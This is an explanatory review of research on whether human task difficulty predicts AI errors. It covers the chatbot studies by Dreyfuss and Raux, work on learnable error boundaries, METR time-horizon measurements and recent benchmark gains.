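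The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which two users had asked the chatbot Dewey the same thing and it had misunderstood both. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question that way. Raux (2024), in *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, had registered this plan to measure reasonableness first and its effect on users afterwards. In one of the five final pairs, both users asked which car seat to buy. Dewey told one where in the car to install the seat and advised the other on brands of baby food. Both answers received the lowest possible median rating for usefulness, but parents thought a reasonable human would be much less likely to make the baby food mistake.

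In the experiment, 905 people who had young children, were expecting or hoped to conceive read five of Dewey's answers. The first three were useful and the same for everyone. The last two were useless, and 451 participants read the more reasonable answer from each pair while the other 454 read the less reasonable one.

| | Saw reasonable mistakes | Saw unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
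| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Participants also lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy more after unreasonable mistakes. After the first useless answer, those who had seen an unreasonable one estimated Dewey's accuracy about 14 points lower than the other group did.

The figures for later use are valuable because they record what people did outside the survey, but they amount to roughly 15 people versus 6. There is stronger evidence for the difference in link choice (p = .005, compared with .045 for later use).

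The two sets of answers may also not have been equally useless. The answers in each pair had the same median usefulness rating, and no difference in average usefulness was statistically significant. But the more reasonable answer had the higher average in all five pairs, by up to 0.57 on a five-point scale, and only about 26 parents rated each conversation. The researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, but slightly more helpful answers may still explain some of the effect.

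It is harder to judge here than in the mathematics experiment whether participants were wrong to react this way. Dewey was the same chatbot for both groups, and users rated most of its answers as very useful, so those who saw the baby food answer ended up with too low an opinion of it. But they didn't know how Dewey worked. If chatbots that make absurd mistakes also tend to make more mistakes, then an absurd mistake is a good reason to expect others. Dreyfuss and Raux argue from Dewey's design that it is not such a reason, but they did not test this by comparing different chatbots.

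### When a sensible default becomes a mistake

The same doubt applies to projection in general. A person who knows almost nothing about how a chatbot works needs a starting point, and human performance is the most familiar one. Dreyfuss and Raux accept this. They decline to call projection a bias and say that relying on such a starting point "could be entirely rational". A person could instead ignore human difficulty and learn from scratch how well the AI does on each kind of task. This avoids being misled, but it takes many more observations, and in the meantime the person may not use an AI that would have helped them.

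The objection is persuasive as a defence of the user, but a reasonable starting point can still mislead, and whether it does depends first on the AI. The researchers gave the same 414 questions to two other systems, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each point of human difficulty, almost exactly the slope that participants had expected of ChatGPT. People who had expected the same of Bard would have been too optimistic about its overall score but right about how quickly its success rate fell as difficulty rose. Projection therefore misled people about ChatGPT but would have been a fair guide to Bard, a chatbot of the same period, and users had no easy way of knowing which chatbot it would work for.

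It also becomes a mistake when people hold on to it after they have better information. In the derivation of the formula, λ should shrink as information accumulates. If someone's initial guess about a kind of task is as reliable as each piece of information about it, λ should be 0.5 after one piece and 0.1 after nine independent pieces. People may not adjust this far. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that participants' pictures of other agents never fully captured the agents' separate strengths and weaknesses. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, some people still over-used an AI after 60 rounds of delegating problems and seeing the results.

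A mistaken expectation does harm only if it changes what the person does. Participants expected ChatGPT to fail about 10 percent of the easiest questions, and it failed about 20 percent. If an undetected error is eight times as bad as having to check, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 12.5 percent, so someone who expected 10 percent would skip checks they should have made. At the 5 percent threshold in the earlier example, they would check anyway. If an error is only three times as bad as having to check, the threshold is 33 percent, and they would be right not to check.

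On the hardest questions, participants made the opposite mistake and trusted the AI too little. They expected a failure rate of about 35 percent, but the true rate was again 20 percent. If an error is four times as bad as a check, they would check answers that were reliable enough to accept.

### An old chatbot and new users

ChatGPT 3.5 is a very old model, and Dreyfuss and Raux warn against treating its scores as a description of the best systems. In their data, GPT-4's estimated success rate was 98 percent on the easiest questions and declined only slightly as questions got harder. People who expected of GPT-4 what these participants expected of ChatGPT would have underrated it at every level of difficulty, and most of all on the hardest questions. When people judge a strong model's school mathematics by what humans find hard, they therefore mainly under-rely on it for hard problems, because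 it makes few errors on easy ones. They may still over-rely on a model wherever it fails at things people find easy.

Users have also changed. In late 2023, only 24 percent of the participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance said they had ever interacted with an AI. People who now use chatbots every day know much more about them, and if the formula is right, they should project human difficulty onto AI less. But they might have learned the wrong lessons if, like the user of Assistant B, they seldom check easy answers.

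No one appears to have published a replication of either experiment with a newer model. The closest recent test is the diagram-drawing experiment by Anthis and colleagues. They found no significant effect from errors on easy tasks, which counts somewhat against a strong form of projection, but they measured willingness to use the tool rather than predictions for particular tasks. A better test would be to show experienced users a current model solving a hard problem, then ask them how likely it is to get an easy one right.

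## The view that learnable errors matter more than humanlike ones

Anthis and colleagues argue that people can depend on a machine whose errors are nothing like human ones, as long as they can learn the pattern of those errors. Their example is a pocket calculator, which can multiply eight-digit numbers instantly but can't read a sentence. No person has this mix of abilities, but nobody is misled by it because everyone knows what calculators do.

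If so, the poor predictions that Dreyfuss and Raux recorded may be due mainly to inexperience. Participants made their ten guesses about ChatGPT without seeing any results, and they might have improved with practice.

Unhumanlike errors can be an advantage. Anthis and colleagues point out that a person and an AI with the same knowledge may do no better together than either would alone. Suppose again that people get 95 percent of easy tasks right and 40 percent of hard ones, and that a user has 50 of each. Assistant A does better than people on both kinds, with 98 and 62 percent, so a user who can't check its answers should give it all 100 tasks and can expect 80 right. Assistant B gets 80 percent of each kind right. A user who knows this can do the easy tasks, give B the hard ones, and expect 87 or 88 right. The user gets more tasks right with B, whose errors are less humanlike, but has to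 know its error pattern and do half the work.

### Bids for an unreliable tool

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthis and colleagues used a tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. Each of the 577 participants, all adults in the United States, first watched the tool make ten attempts. For each attempt, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and the instructions someone had written for it, then predicted whether the tool would succeed. They earned $0.10 for each correct prediction.

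The simplest diagrams were chains of three items, and the most complex had seven items and a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones. The attempts ran from easiest to hardest or from hardest to easiest, to make the pattern easier to spot.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each one it drew correctly. After each bid, the researchers drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not the bid, and wrote instructions for the tool. Under this rule, people who care only about their average earnings should bid exactly what they think the chance is worth, because a lower bid risks missing a good price and a higher one risks overpaying. For example, someone who expects the tool to succeed 60 percent of the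 time should bid $0.30.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate that the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors lowered bids, as the researchers had expected. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had expected them to (the averages were $0.23 and $0.25, p = .161). The type of error also did not matter more when there were several errors than when there was one.

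The success rates implied by the bids fell by only 12 points, while the rates participants had seen fell by 40. Some people probably bid low because they disliked the risk or doubted their own ability to write good instructions, so bids are an imprecise measure of what people believed about the tool.

### Alignment and clarity

The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to make the tool seem unpredictable, and people to pay less for it as a result. To explain why this didn't happen, they separate two properties of an AI's error profile. Alignment is how well the profile fits what the user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do.

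Alignment makes clarity easier, because a user whose expectations are roughly right can generalise from a few examples. But users can also gain clarity without alignment, through long experience or because the pattern is easy to notice. The calculator has both alignment and clarity, although it is not humanlike at all. Because a chatbot's conversation invites comparison with a person, its alignment may depend largely on humanlikeness.

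Anthis and colleagues think the error patterns in both versions of their tool were similarly clear, since "fails on simple diagrams" is as easy to grasp as "fails on complex diagrams". Their experiment therefore varied alignment and kept clarity roughly constant. It supports the claim that alignment matters little when the pattern is clear, but it does not test whether clarity matters more. To test this, they propose making the errors random or dependent on something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than a misaligned one.

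Clarity in this sense is a feeling of certainty, and a user may feel certain but be wrong about the pattern of errors. Only accurate knowledge of that pattern would help them decide which answers to check.

### What the null result rules out

The two groups' average bids differed by about $0.01 before rounding, with a standard error of about $0.01. A 95 percent interval therefore runs from roughly −$0.01 to $0.03. Even with the largest possible rounding error, its upper end stays below $0.05, the effect the researchers had named in advance as meaningful.

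The result does not rule out a smaller effect that might still matter. Each extra failure lowered bids by about 1.5 cents, so a difference of 3 cents would mean that seeing easy errors instead of hard ones lowered bids as much as two more failures in ten. The researchers reported that three easy errors lowered bids at least as much as five hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents. But going from three errors to five changes bids by only about 2 cents, whether the errors are easy or hard, so this test could be met even if easy errors lowered bids no more than hard ones.

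Participants also saw a summary of the ten results, including the percentage of errors, just before they bid. In the sentence-classification experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, people had to judge accuracy for themselves, and obvious errors could distort their judgment. People may be able to ignore how foolish an error was when they can see the error rate, but chatbot users seldom can.

The average bids also can't show whether anyone had learned the pattern. Two of the eight new diagrams were easy, four were of medium difficulty and two were hard. A participant who understood that the tool failed on easy diagrams should have bid low on the easy pair and high on the hard pair, and one who had seen the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. Both would have averaged about the same as someone who had noticed only the error rate and bid the same amount every time.

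However, participants also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" on a questionnaire before and after the experiment, and easy errors lowered these ratings more than hard ones did. The p-value was .036 on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given about .07. The statements are about AI in general, so easy errors may harm AI's reputation without changing what people will pay for a particular tool whose record they have just seen.

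Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid roughly $0.10 less than those who had seen five hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. This would make sense if people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI until they know more about it.

The analysis was exploratory, and some of its standard errors look too small. A comparison within one condition, with about a sixth of the participants, has about the same standard error as the main comparison of all 577. The analysis may have treated each person's eight bids as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

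### Simple and consistent errors

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence on clarity, from an experiment with a much simpler AI. It studied how people learn an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin said whether each one was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to compute the correct answer for no gain or loss. Accepting therefore paid off on average only when Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right.

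The researchers had chosen at random what counted as a defect, so participants could not judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning when to distrust Marvin. On average, they improved with practice.

One participant's record shows how uneven this learning can be. Marvin failed on small circles. The participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too, but later made another mistake on a red one. After that, the participant worked out that colour was irrelevant and made no more mistakes.

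Bansal and colleagues varied how simple the boundary was. People scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores were also generally lower when the objects had more visible features, which give people more rules to consider. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 two-feature rules such as "small and circular", and six features allow 60.

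They also varied how consistent the boundary was. In three versions, Marvin never failed outside its weak area and failed inside it 100, 85 or 70 percent of the time. The share of participants who made the right choice rose over time in all three, though they found it harder to trust Marvin when its failures were less regular. In a fourth version, Marvin failed 85 percent of the time inside its weak area and 15 percent outside it, and the share who chose correctly stayed close to half.

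This is the most important result for users of chatbots, which can fail almost anywhere, but the payments may explain part of it. Accepting an answer outside Marvin's weak area earned 4 cents when Marvin never failed there, but an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) when it failed there 15 percent of the time. Some participants may have seen the pattern and decided that accepting wasn't worth the risk.

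Each condition had only 25 participants, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried but struggled to learn the pattern, so the results probably make learning look somewhat easier than it is.

Marvin's errors were also neither humanlike nor unhumanlike. Participants had no expectations about whether small circles are hard for a machine, so they had nothing to unlearn. The experiment shows that people can learn a clear error pattern when they start without expectations, but it doesn't test the projection view, which is about people who start with wrong ones.

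Users who stop expecting AI to make more errors on questions that people find harder may still gain little. In the study by Dreyfuss and Raux, ChatGPT failed about equally often on easy and hard questions, so learning this would not tell users which answers to check. They would need some other feature that separates good answers from bad ones, and there may not be one that people can see.

### Predicting machines that nobody scripted

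Marvin's errors followed a rule that the researchers wrote, but a trained system may not follow any rule that a person could state. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested how well people predict such a system. They used a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. People tend to steady the ship above the landing pad and then bring it down. The AI, which had taught itself by playing many games, usually came down outside the flags and slid the ship along the ground.

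The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds each, and most never landed successfully. They then watched the first part of 20 landing attempts by the AI and 20 by a human player, and predicted whether each would succeed. In both sets, 60 percent of the attempts succeeded. The students were right about 59 percent of the time for the AI and about 9 percentage points more often for the human. They could have predicted the AI just as well by answering "success" every time.

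The students also didn't notice the difference. When they estimated how many predictions they had got right, they gave similar numbers for the AI and the human. Those who were better at the game were no better at predicting but thought they were.

The gap was about the same whether or not the students knew who was flying, which suggests it came from the AI's unfamiliar way of moving rather than from general beliefs about machines. But the researchers never told the students how the landings ended, so the experiment did not test whether they could have learned to read the AI's movements.

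Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, did give feedback. Their 149 participants predicted whether an image classifier would label pictures as baseball-related, and learned its answer after each one. The classifier labeled 14 pictures correctly in each of three sets of 20. Participants who saw only the picture correctly predicted its answer for an average of 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 pictures in the three sets. They would have done better by assuming that the classifier was always right. One participant wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion".

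For each picture in the last two sets, another group also saw four pictures that the classifier treated as similar. They scored 14.3 in the final set, barely more than if they had always trusted the classifier. The trial was short, at sixty pictures, and the researchers had deliberately chosen awkward ones. Still, the contrast with Marvin suggests that feedback is not enough if the errors follow no pattern that people can recognise.

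### Why projection predicts all-or-nothing use

People may also fail to learn because they misread the feedback. Dreyfuss and Raux argue this with a model of someone who assigns tasks, some easy for people and some hard, to either people or an AI. This person knows how well people do, but learns about the AI only from the tasks it receives. The person also treats the AI's ability as a single number and fully projects human difficulty onto the AI (λ = 1 in their formula).

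The success rates from their experiment show what happens next.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best plan is to use the AI only for the hard problems. Suppose the person starts this way and sees it solve 66 percent of them. If the person assumes these problems are hard for the AI too, they will conclude that it is far more able than people. Under the logistic version of the ability model, an agent this able should solve 96 percent of the easy problems, so the person gives it those as well.

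It then solves only 66 percent of the easy problems. This lowers the person's estimate of its ability, but that estimate is a single number that has to fit the results on both easy and hard problems. If there are equal numbers of each, the best compromise predicts that the AI will solve 90 percent of the easy problems and 42 percent of the hard ones. Both predictions are wrong, but they are higher than the figures for people, so the person keeps using the AI for everything. More results of the same kind won't change this.

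Someone who starts by giving the AI only easy problems will see it do worse than people, conclude it is less able, and stop using it. Someone who never uses it sees no results, so they can stay pessimistic forever. In this model, using the AI for one kind of task and people for the other is never stable. Economists call the stable outcomes Berk-Nash equilibria, in which a person acts sensibly on a belief that fits the results as well as their own mistaken model allows.

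Projection can lead people to use an AI too little as well as too much. In the logistic version, with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the person keeps using the AI for everything only if its success rates on the two kinds add up to more than people's. Here the AI's total is 132 and people's is 101. An AI that solved 50 percent of the easy problems and 40 percent of the hard ones would total 90, so the person would reject it even though it beats people on hard problems by 17 points.

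The model assumes that people never question their assumptions. In reality, someone who expects 90 percent and keeps seeing 66 might begin to wonder.

### Sixty choices with feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model by letting people learn from experience. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems in random order, 30 of each kind, with a coloured border marking the kind. They assigned each problem to a random person or to the AI, saw whether their choice solved it, and earned 3 cents if it did. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

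For one group, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other, it was called a "black box", and the instructions avoided making it sound like a person. The researchers assumed that people would rely less on human difficulty to predict how the black box would perform.

| Final choice | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
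|---|---|---|
| AI for all the problems | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the hard problems only, the best choice | 55% | 73% |

Both differences are in the direction the projection view predicts. In these small groups, 34 percent is 20 people and 15 percent is 9. The gap in over-adoption could plausibly be from about 4 to 35 percentage points, and the gap in best choices from about 1 to 35.

In an earlier sample, with groups of 150 and 159 people, participants also used the black box for everything less often than Morgan, but they made the best choice no more often with it. The problems in that sample were not labeled as grade-school or high-school level, and Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which ones were harder for people, so they added labels for the second sample. The evidence that a less humanlike AI reduces over-adoption is therefore fairly good, but the evidence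 that it improves people's choices rests on the second, smaller sample.

The results also suggest that people can learn to predict an AI whose errors don't follow human difficulty. According to the model, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on using it for hard problems only, yet more than half of the people with Morgan did. Their predictions also became more accurate. At first, they expected Morgan to solve an average of 89 percent of the easy problems and 79 percent of the hard ones. By the end, those averages had fallen to 71 and 70 percent, close to the true 66 percent for both.

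By then, they also thought people would solve 72 percent of the easy problems, when the true figure was 78 percent. They saw Morgan and people as about equally good at these problems, so giving them to Morgan was understandable. The black-box group ended up estimating 61 percent for the AI and 69 percent for people, which favoured the right choice of giving the problems to people.

Chance must have misled some participants too. Participants with Morgan gave it an average of 14 easy problems and gave the other 16 to people. With so few results, someone with no preconceptions who compared the two success rates would, about a quarter of the time, find Morgan at least as good as people. The mistake also had little effect on scores, since using the AI for everything yields an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

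However, the difference between the two groups is hard to attribute to chance. The humanlike presentation raised people's initial opinion of the AI, but the gap in over-adoption stayed at about 20 points after the researchers adjusted for this. In the earlier sample, people who rated Morgan highly on easy problems also tended to rate it highly on hard ones, even after 60 rounds, while for the black box no clear link remained by the end. This suggests that a humanlike AI encourages people to think of it as having one general ability, and that some keep doing so despite the results.

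### Learning a system that keeps changing

The participants in this experiment had unusually good conditions for learning because they knew each problem's type and found out at once whether the answer was right. Even so, 14 results are far too few to tell a 66 percent success rate from a 78 percent one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, someone would need to see the AI attempt about 216 easy problems and people attempt another 216. They would also need new results for each other kind of task.

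Users may also be too slow to learn how accurate an AI is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests that they react too little to both its successes and its failures. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes users who tested an AI partner on moves where the right answer seemed obvious, hoping to learn when to rely on it later. This is a good way to find errors on easy moves, but if the AI's errors are unlike human ones, users learn little from it about how the AI will do on hard moves. Yet Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that an AI's usefulness depends on whether users can find the areas where it is reliable, as well as on its average quality.

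Calculators have had the same strengths and weaknesses for decades, whereas developers replace the models behind chatbots every few months. A new model may be more accurate overall but fail on cases where the old one was reliable. In a related study, Bansal and colleagues report that such updates could make people and AI perform worse together.

This can happen under Marvin's payment scheme. Suppose Marvin gets 80 of 100 objects right and fails on all 20 small circles, and a user has learned to compute the answer for those. The user earns 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 90 percent, so that it gets every small circle right but fails on 10 red squares. A user who keeps the old habits still computes the answers for the circles and accepts everything else, including the 10 new errors, and earns 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 cents, or $1.20. A user who had learned the new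 pattern would earn $3.60.

Users may be slow to notice such a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse. It also cites evidence that just telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures.

Frequent updates therefore weaken the case for errors that are learnable but not humanlike. If an AI failed where people fail, users could apply their expectations from ordinary life to each new version without first seeing hundreds of results. Users of an AI with a different pattern of errors have to learn that pattern, and an update may change it before the effort has been worthwhile.

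Developers can reduce this problem by making updates compatible with what users already know. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent, in the example. They recommend training new versions to avoid errors where users have learned to trust the system. If the update had corrected Marvin's errors on 10 of the 20 small circles and introduced no new ones, the user with old habits would still have earned $3.20. That user would have missed only the extra $0.40 from accepting the newly correct answers.

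## The view that AI failures follow human difficulty closely enough

Some AI systems fail more often on tasks that people find harder, as Bard did on school mathematics in 2023. People who think human difficulty is a good enough guide to AI failures in general usually claim both that AI failures already become more common as tasks get harder for people and that the remaining errors on easy tasks are disappearing quickly. The two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

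### Human time and AI success

The most detailed evidence for the first claim comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Their 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. One three-second task was to say which of four files was a shell script, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

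The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted each task about eight times.

The models' average success rate fell as human time rose. The logarithm of human time explained about 83 percent of the variation, a correlation of 0.91. Any two models' results correlated at only 0.73 on average, so human timings predicted the models' average success better than one model's results predicted another's. This comparison somewhat favors the human timings, because an average over 13 models is less noisy than one model's record. Still, for an AI like Assistant B, whose errors are unrelated to human difficulty, the correlation would be about zero.

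Long tasks should be hard for people and machines alike because they usually have more steps that depend on each other, and one mistake can spoil the rest. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself will complete a 10-step task about 90 percent of the time and a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time.

### What a 50 percent horizon means

Kwa and colleagues used this relationship to score each model. They fitted the curve

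P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the human time of tasks on which the curve gives it an even chance. This is the logistic model that Dreyfuss and Raux used for ability, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1, so the odds of success are roughly h/t.

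| Time the task takes a person | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 3 minutes | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Users could use a curve like this to decide what to check. If checking is worthwhile for a user above a 5 percent chance of error, they would accept work that takes a person three minutes or less and check anything longer. The limit would also rise with each generation of models, since the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

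### Where the curve fits badly

Such a rule depends on results on short tasks, and models occasionally fail short tasks that should be very easy. In a research note, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, and changed all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because the easy failures had been making the fitted curve shallower.

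This doesn't mean that errors on easy tasks were common. The logistic curve puts the probability of failure on a very short task near zero, so a few such failures can shift it a long way. People also make mistakes on trivial tasks, perhaps once in every 100 or 200 attempts, according to research the note mentions.

A bigger problem lies in the middle of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models, which by then covered 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate the shape of the relationship between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. Human time was a good predictor overall, but difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

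Many of the tasks people give a chatbot would probably take them between 2 and 30 minutes, and within that range, knowing how long a task would take a person helps little in deciding which answers to check. The strong overall correlation comes from comparing tasks that differ far more in length, with the longest taking about 100,000 times as long as the shortest.

Tasks that take people the same time also differ greatly in how often a model succeeds at them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same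 result in 83 percent of cases. They would have expected about 60 percent if the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a person.

Something other than how long a task takes people therefore determines many of these outcomes, and different models partly share it. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models' results even after allowing for task length. This gives some support to the view that users can learn where an AI fails, because part of what they learn about one model should carry over to the next. But they would have to learn it from the AI's record, since they can't infer it from how hard a task is for people.

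### Difficult for whom

How long a task takes people is also a different measure from how many people get it wrong. Copying out a long list takes hours but isn't hard. Kwa and colleagues timed only successful attempts, so a task that many people failed could still have a short human time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent but barely changed how fast they grew.

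The choice of whom to time matters even more. Kwa and colleagues tested real problems from METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the staff's times predicted. Someone who judges a task by how quickly they could do it themselves may therefore expect too much of an AI, because much of their speed comes from knowing the project. The sample was only five problems, but the same misjudgment could easily happen in any office.

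### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score the results. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a resource that the agent could use up. Each additional kind lowered success by roughly 8 percent compared with the rate expected from the task's length. No task had more than 8 of the 16, but Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

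METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

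A horizon measured on one kind of work may therefore be badly wrong for another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measure. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR's own measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

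These results show that the horizon changes from one kind of work to another, but human time could still rank tasks correctly within each kind. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide the best evidence on this possibility, and it counts against it. They gave 41 language models more than 12,000 examples of text-based work from across the American economy, and people with experience of each job rated the answers. About 60 percent of the answers were usable without edits. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered that share by only about 6.6 percentage points. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve, the same increase would lower success from 60 percent to about 13 percent.

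Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how long a task takes a human and whether AI succeeds at it in roughly half of the job families (broad groups of related occupations). Their fitted line implies that about 32 percent of answers to ten-minute tasks were not usable as they stood, compared with about 43 percent for eight-hour tasks. A user who checked only the long tasks would miss many bad answers to shorter ones.

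The true relationship may be somewhat steeper. The workers reported how long each task takes, whereas METR timed most of its tasks, and random errors in such reports make a slope look flatter. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer ones outperformed the older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so the slope did not get steeper as models improved.

### Asking experts what is hard

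People can also judge difficulty directly, instead of using time as a stand-in. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judgements predict where models fail, using 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments all came from papers published after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results in training, and the researchers turned off web search.

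Fifteen models answered the questions, and so did human experts in the relevant subfields. Both groups also rated each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for feasibility, meaning whether someone could predict the outcome without running the experiment. The models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and the experts got about 20 percent right.

The models' ratings barely predicted their accuracy, which was no higher on the questions they rated highly feasible than on those they rated infeasible. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they considered least feasible to about 80 percent on those they considered most feasible.

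The models, too, were more accurate on questions that the experts had rated as easier and more feasible. A human expert could therefore provide part of the warning that Schneier and Sanders complained was missing when language models are wrong.

This is good evidence for the first claim, but none of the questions was easy for most people, so the study can't show whether human judgement catches errors on easy questions. The experts also rated each question as part of trying to answer it, which is much more work than glancing at a finished answer. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions themselves. If a description of an experiment leaves too much open, nobody can predict the result, so people and models will both fail, even if they think very differently.

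### Easy tests that models soon passed

The second claim concerns errors on tasks that people can do and models can't. The best recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which the player has to work out the rules of small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent.

By November, according to posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. Scores on the test's predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, rose similarly over a longer period. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025, and 18 months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

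These are very large improvements, and a user who still assumes that AI can't handle unfamiliar puzzles is out of date. But the tests don't quite measure how often AI fails at tasks people find easy. People could solve every environment, though most people may not have solved each one. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that 62 percent of recorded human attempts on ARC-AGI-2 succeeded, so those puzzles are much harder for people than deciding whether to take the car to the repair shop.

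GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points lower on the standard setup than on the adapted one, so its failures depended partly on the software around it. Someone who reads about its perfect score on the adapted setup and then uses the model in another product may encounter errors that the adapted setup had removed.

### Is jaggedness a passing stage?

If gaps like these keep closing, jaggedness may last only while AI is far ahead of people at some things and still catching up at others. Pueyo makes a strong version of this argument, predicting that even AI's weakest abilities will soon exceed any human's.

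Margondai and colleagues provide some support for a weaker version of this view. On tests where AI has overtaken human experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below them to above them in only one or two years. They add that people's remaining advantages have been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. In 2023, people scored 92 percent and GPT-4 scored 15 percent on GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people, but AI agents have improved substantially since then. In a two-task illustration by Morris and colleagues, the jaggedness index also fell from one Gemini model to the next, because the newer model improved most where the older one was weakest.

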